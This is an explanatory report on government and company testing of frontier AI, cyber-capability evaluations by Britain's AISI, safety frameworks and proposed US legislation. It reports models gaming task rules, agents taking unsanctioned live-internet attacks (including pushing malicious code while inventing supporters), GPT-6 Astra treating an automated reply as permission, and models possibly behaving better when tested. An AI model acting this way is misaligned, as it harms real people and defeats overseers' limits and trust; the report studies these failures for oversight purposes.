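AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the result did not show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

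A failed test can reveal even less about a model's abilities. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the industrial part. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

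With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent for three successes and 26 to 88 percent for six. However, the results on Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer version was stronger.

Small samples are worse still at revealing rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

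**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If a model misbehaves once in 100 runs on average, a tester who runs it ten times has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it misbehave, and would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

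Thresholds can also be hard to choose. For its chemistry and biology questions, AISI used human experts' scores, which were 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. Frontier models have far surpassed the biology score. But a model that answers questions well may still be a poor laboratory assistant, so AISI also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

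Models sometimes pass tests by cheating. AISI gave cyber tasks with clear rules to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to get around the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A tester who doesn't read the transcripts could mistake some of these runs for genuine successes. Testers could also underestimate the danger if a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would elsewhere. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to tell a test from real use as a dangerous capability.

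### Who tested first

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 along with the results of tests by outside experts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. They were ineffective at this in preliminary tests, though ARC did not test the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI and ARC share the credit for the test, since OpenAI provided access and ARC designed it. ARC's testing team later became METR.

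Shevlane and colleagues published their paper two months later. Google DeepMind researchers led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and nonprofits. They listed nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyberattack, deception, help with weapons and the ability to spread to other computers. They found very few existing tests for harm on an extreme scale, and too few outside auditors.

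The British government had already announced a taskforce on these models, with £100 million in initial funding, in April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4 came out. The taskforce became AISI that November. By 5 February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release, and on 20 May it published its first technical results, which covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities and how well they act on their own. The American government's testing centre followed in November 2024 with a joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

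OpenAI published test results, which are level 3 on the scale used here, 14 months before the British government and 20 months before the American government. The lead over Britain falls to about 11 months if it is measured to AISI's announcement that it had begun pre-release testing. Either government may have tested models earlier in secret.

Some of this lead was unavoidable, because nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model until the company provides it. Britain caught up partly by hiring people from the companies and universities that had started the work. Jade Leung was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the DeepMind-led paper, and a year later she was AISI's chief technology officer. By then AISI had also recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford.

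### What AISI has found about cyberattacks

AISI has repeatedly found faster progress than it expected. In December 2025 the British science department announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI. According to the announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

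By February 2026 AISI estimated internally that task length was doubling every 4.7 months, while its official figure was still eight months. Over a year, the official rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the faster rate by almost six. AISI published the new estimate in May, so for about three months anyone who relied on the official figure would have badly underestimated the pace. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also exceeded the faster trend.

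These estimates use the same approach as METR's time horizons but require an 80 percent success rate. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to compare old and new models. With this limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The trend did not depend on any single model, since the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. But AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a similar but slower rate, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI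 offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

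In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

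AISI had created some of the conditions for this. It had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. OpenAI notes that the instructions did specify which networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. But nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet against other people, and AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

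These conditions make the incident weak evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use. They also show that AISI failed to anticipate a danger in its own laboratory. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and said it would ask METR for an independent review.

AISI then used the incident to design a better test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI placed the model in a simulation where it could attempt a similar attack without reaching anyone real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives these results, again with OpenAI's filters switched off:

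| Model | Runs with a completed unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. It often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

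This tested the model's inclinations as well as its abilities. The test's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. AISI also acknowledged that learning from past incidents helps it find related failures, but that finding new kinds remains an unsolved problem.

### A forecast that failed

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps and left no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2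 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even allowing for chance, 12 successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least about 74 percent under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

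The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled OpenAI's safeguards and some of the network's standard protections, and no security team was monitoring the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

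Even so, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That claim needs qualifying, because a network without the set-up error might have stopped some runs. But larger budgets or help from a skilled person could have improved the models' results.

### What each side can see

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra earlier. Under its safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for the unreleased model. In September, after the model had broken through the protections of a web browser and a hardened operating system, OpenAI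 concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level.

AISI's researchers said in December their results supported this rating, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The public therefore heard about the danger from the company roughly three months before the British government confirmed it. AISI may have known something earlier, since it had tested Astra for other behaviour before the September release.

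Another outside test gave a less alarming result. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra tasks against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard tasks but solved none in the top category, "Elite". Readers might have doubted OpenAI's rating if they had seen only this result, but would have found it obvious if they had seen only Zero Energy. Both tests concern well-protected targets, but success against one doesn't guarantee success against the other.

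A developer has an advantage before a model is finished because it can test smaller or earlier versions for warning signs, repeat the tests at intervals during training, and slow down or stop if the results are bad. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this internal testing, because a company's researchers know how the model works and usually have deeper access to it than outsiders do.

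A government institute can compare rival companies' models on the same tasks, sometimes before release and with their filters removed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. A company testing only its own models could not have known that two competing developers had reached almost the same level.

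Comparisons like this also help estimate when dangerous abilities will spread. AISI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By July 2026 the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Diario TI reports an official forecast from Haigh that abilities like those in the Zero Energy test will reach open-weight models during 2027.

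Government testers sometimes find faults that a company has missed. In July 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the centre's mix of expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents.

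But the centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent only because OpenAI agreed to provide it, and Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary agreements for early access. The European Union has legal powers to demand information, appoint outside experts to evaluate models and order companies to fix them. However, according to The Indian Express, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, the stage when companies see most, so the EU can use these powers mostly after release.

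Independent testers face the same problem. METR is freer to criticise a company than the company's own staff are, and AISI asked it to check AISI's work for mistakes. But METR also needs a company's permission to study unreleased models, and Anthropic's redactions to its November report meant that outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement.

### Staff and money

The cost of running a test is a poor guide to what a government needs to spend. At the median price of $168 a run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, but building the network took specialists from AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC five months. Skilled people are therefore a bigger constraint than computing for a test like this, and AISI now needs a harder test.

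Britain has the strongest government testing programme among those whose work is public. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and by February 2026 its grant programme for alignment research had attracted £27 million, some of it from outside partners. In spring 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, claimed that Britain had the world's most advanced capabilities for understanding frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. The claim is plausible if she was comparing Britain only with other governments, but AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is a reason to doubt that it understands the models better than their developers do.

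The EU has broader legal powers but fewer people to use them. The AI safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office has about 40 staff, according to the Indian Express. The Commission did not appoint the 60-member scientific panel that advises on frontier models until June 2026, two years after the EU adopted the AI Act. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, said officials had aimed to pass the law and think about implementation later. An amendment is meant to provide more resources.

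The United States, where the leading companies are based, opened its centre as the AI Safety Institute and has renamed it twice. Kornbluh describes its new testing programme as secret and voluntary. She puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Congress allotted the centre up to $10 million in March 2024, which matches her figure, but hers is a critic's estimate for 2026, not an official figure.

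The centre's budget also leaves out testing elsewhere in the federal government. The US Department of Energy has a tool, Stormbreaker, for testing how AI could help defend or attack critical infrastructure such as the power grid. It makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. This avoids one of AISI's recurring problems, which is that the next model passes a fixed-difficulty test every time.

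## Written plans of companies and governments

A test result protects people only if someone has decided what to do about it. Developers began publishing these decisions in 2023 as frontier safety frameworks, and governments later wrote much the same format into law. The plans differ in what triggers them, what they then require, who checks compliance, and how easily the developer or government that wrote them can drop them.

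### Three company frameworks

Anthropic published the first such plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and thanked the testing nonprofit now called METR for its help. The policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed ASL-3 protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards.

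OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels", in May 2024. The company planned to retest its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and expected to have the whole framework working by early 2025.

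All three companies have since rewritten their plans. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and started tracking AI self-improvement. That September, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its plan and began to address models that might resist their operators' attempts to correct or shut them down. The table covers these 2025 versions and Anthropic's February 2026 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
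|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A model reaches, or may have reached, a threshold such as helping with biological weapons or doubling the pace of AI progress | A "High" or "Critical" rating in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | A model reaches a critical capability level |
| What does it then require? | Safeguards, and a published account of the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development as well at "Critical" | Safeguards, and a review of the remaining risk before release |
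| Who checks? | Anthropic's staff and board, with outside reviewers for some reports | OpenAI managers advise, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision | Google's own committees |
| How do rivals affect it? | Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system, on certain conditions | Google may not adopt some protections if other developers don't |

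Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reach level 4, a written plan with triggers. Anthropic reached it three months before OpenAI and eight months before Google DeepMind. A trigger does not have to stop a release. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the company's highest rating for cyberattack in September 2026 and released a restricted version the same month.

### From a test result to a safeguard

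The best public example of a company applying a threshold is Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a biological or similar weapon and use it. In one test, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent.

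A better plan on paper does not prove that someone could build a working weapon, so the result did not show that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule this out and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released the model on 22 May. It added filters that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person to approve sensitive access.

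Anthropic did roughly what its policy had set out in advance, while the evidence was still uncertain. But it also chose the test, ran it and judged the result. Eight days before the release, it had weakened the ASL-3 security standard that it then met, by dropping the requirement to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions from the start. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later version added that if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own.

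On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it commits to delaying development over catastrophic risks only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while others went ahead. Under the new version, Anthropic relies more on openness, setting public safety goals and reporting regularly on its models' risks.

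Kaplan's argument has some force, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a pledge that binds a company only while it is ahead stops applying in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest, and the company itself judges whether it is ahead. If every developer reasoned this way, none would stop in a close race, however dangerous their models became. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it either misjudged how much a lone pause would hurt it or made a promise that it would keep only while doing so was easy.

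Anthropic can still choose to slow down without the pledge. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Dario Amodei as saying in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

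Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the April 2025 version clause by clause in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They asked whether each clause demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action, and for whom. They define a demand as something people can't work around.

One analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found no requirements in it. The framework requests tests for dangers in only three areas, and gives lower priority or none to the other 21 of the 24 kinds of AI risk on the checklist used in the analysis. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. The analysis also concludes that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm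 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This is weak support for the first finding, because the same argument would apply to any written commitment, however strict. Their claim about "medium" models rests on OpenAI's decision to drop the label because it had made no practical difference, which is weak support for the word "encourages".

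The paper also wrongly says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, currently co-leads the board committee that oversees his decisions. It cites an announcement from May 2024, but in September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, without Altman, and be led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The framework also allows the board to reverse a decision, so Altman formally has less freedom than the paper suggests. In practice, though, the board's power has limits. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

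OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The framework is a plan in the sense that it states in advance what OpenAI intends to do, but no one outside the company can use it to make OpenAI act.

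### Grades for planning

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on seven companies from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it into 33 indicators in six areas. One area was existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

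Anthropic did best overall with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. But no company scored above D in existential safety, although several said they expected to build AGI within the decade. One reviewer said none of them had anything like a coherent plan for controlling such systems. Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. The December 2025 edition added an eighth company, Alibaba, and again no company scored above D in existential safety.

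The low grades probably reflect a real gap, though Google DeepMind's complaint is partly fair because graders can only reward what companies disclose. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. But a company with a plan for controlling superintelligence would have good reason to publish it, since doing so would reassure regulators and customers. The frameworks set out what a company will do when a model reaches a certain level of danger, but the companies have written little about how to control a system that far exceeds its overseers. The index doesn't cover governments, so it can't show that they are any better prepared.

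### How few companies plan for this

Companies other than the frontier developers rarely mention these dangers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 most valuable as of 15 December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it described no response to it.

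| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |

Each company in the random sample represents nine companies in the estimates. For discrimination, 41 of the 100 largest companies and 16 of the sampled companies acknowledged the risk, so the estimated share is (41 + 9 × 16) ÷ 1,000, or 18.5 percent. Estimates are rough for risks that few companies acknowledged. For misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

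Of the 100 largest companies, 13 build general-purpose AI. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the other 87 acknowledged misalignment. Companies also did not concentrate on the risks that experts in a companion survey considered most severe. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was slightly negative (−0.16) and not clearly different from zero.

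A company may have worked on AI risks without mentioning them in its annual report, and a food manufacturer has little reason to discuss misaligned AI. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms people usually have in mind when they credit companies with foresight, because both were still private when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample. Any lead on misalignment therefore belongs to a few developers, and even some large companies that build general-purpose AI don't share it.

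### What governments planned

The British government's science office published five scenarios for AI in 2030 just before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries get along. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", systems become so capable that some people think AGI has arrived. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful models spread openly and cause harm through accidents and misuse. The other three describe mass unemployment, a "Wild West" of misuse, and AI that disappoints.

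The five scenarios gave no probabilities and assumed no major new government policies. They reach level 2 rather than level 4 because they don't describe what anyone would do if one of them began to come true. They were still useful to officials because, unlike a single forecast, they presented fast progress and failure side by side.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued six weeks after Anthropic's policy and seven weeks before OpenAI's, came closer to a plan because it had a trigger. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. But the order did not specify what officials would do if the results were alarming, and the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger.

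Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024. It gave the American testing centre 180 days to seek early access to at least two frontier models, and it told other agencies to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. An accompanying framework required people to stay involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Most of the memorandum, though, was about helping the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster.

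President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under 15 months after it was issued. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. A president can revoke an executive order about as easily as a company can rewrite its policy, though people often assume that government plans are more durable.

In December 2025 Congress passed a defence law that told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, what rivals are doing, and how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. Its report is due at the end of January 2027. The requirement to study AGI is a large change from eight years earlier, when JASON's scientists told the Pentagon that they saw no sign of a revolution in AGI.

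In China, a national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre published the second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. They listed loss of control among the risks, and described AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. They also proposed grading risks by severity and building in emergency stops. The framework is at least level 2 on AGI-like dangers, and is more explicit than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But it is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law.

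### From company policy to law

Most government laws on these risks now use a format that originated outside government. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and included "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it recommended. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic was one of them, and its later decision to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise.

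Coggins and colleagues note that the developers helped shape the Seoul commitments, and suggest that companies may use self-regulation partly to prevent outside rules. If that was the aim, self-regulation worked badly, because legislators made the voluntary format compulsory.

The EU acted first, adopting its AI Act in June 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Under a code of practice published in July 2025, developers of such models can comply by writing a safety framework, defining levels of risk, testing whether people could lose control of a model or use it for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the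 Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break its rules for these models.

The first version of Anthropic's plan came nine months before the EU's AI Act and almost three years before the EU could fine a developer for having no plan. The longer gap, however, compares a company's promise with a rule that a government can enforce.

American states followed with laws that Tam describes in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws mainly change who checks developers' safety practices. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Illinois's audits will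 mean the state doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

These laws do less to stop a company from weakening its plan. Under California's law, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A rule of this kind may even discourage ambitious promises, because modest promises are easier to keep.

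### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its other title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and concludes that the country will stick to self-regulation. According to IANS, the one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements.

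The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor whether its models enter other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

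These dates make the accord easier to check, for example by whether a company has an auditor on New Year's Day. But none of the milestones is triggered by what a model can do, and the announcement did not specify what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord therefore falls short of level 4 and is less demanding than the frameworks that three of its signatories had published by 2024.

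The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which must report within 120 days of 4 October. Its deadline is 1 February 2027, within a day or so of the Pentagon committee's. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the United States has its own plan for AGI or only the companies' promises.

### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace those promises with law. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December they had a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills, Senator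 Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

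| Bill | Who would check | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse a licence for release | In the Senate since 3 December |
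| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Original in the House; revision has no Republican sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Pause advanced development and ban superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |

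Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of his bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan might go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She also wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest case of a government trying to plan further ahead than the companies. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. They call the act the first bill to address the pace of development directly, although the bill to ban superintelligence had proposed a complete pause two months earlier.

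Its weakness is that, although the emergency powers would start almost at once, most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different kind of gap: it would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack started inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The bill would also exempt any system that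 earned its operator less than $500 million in the previous year.

The ban has the opposite problem, because its trigger would cover many systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the new department had its staff and rules. Developers had already trained more than 30 models at that scale by mid-2025. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. The second half of that definition would be difficult to apply in court, since nobody can safely test whether a system can disempower humanity. People who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

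Some of the proposals adopt the companies' format. Kornbluh describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for hazard levels modelled partly on biosafety levels, as Anthropic's were in 2023. Under Kelly's plan, federal agencies rather than companies would set the levels and the matching safeguards, and would have six months to publish them.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, borrowing language from California. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. On 30 November, less than four weeks after that report, Amodei published an outline that seems to go further. According to Common Dreams, it would let the government block models that it considers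 unsafe, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But an executive order from President Trump has already ruled out mandatory licences for new models, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects that passing AI legislation will be difficult.

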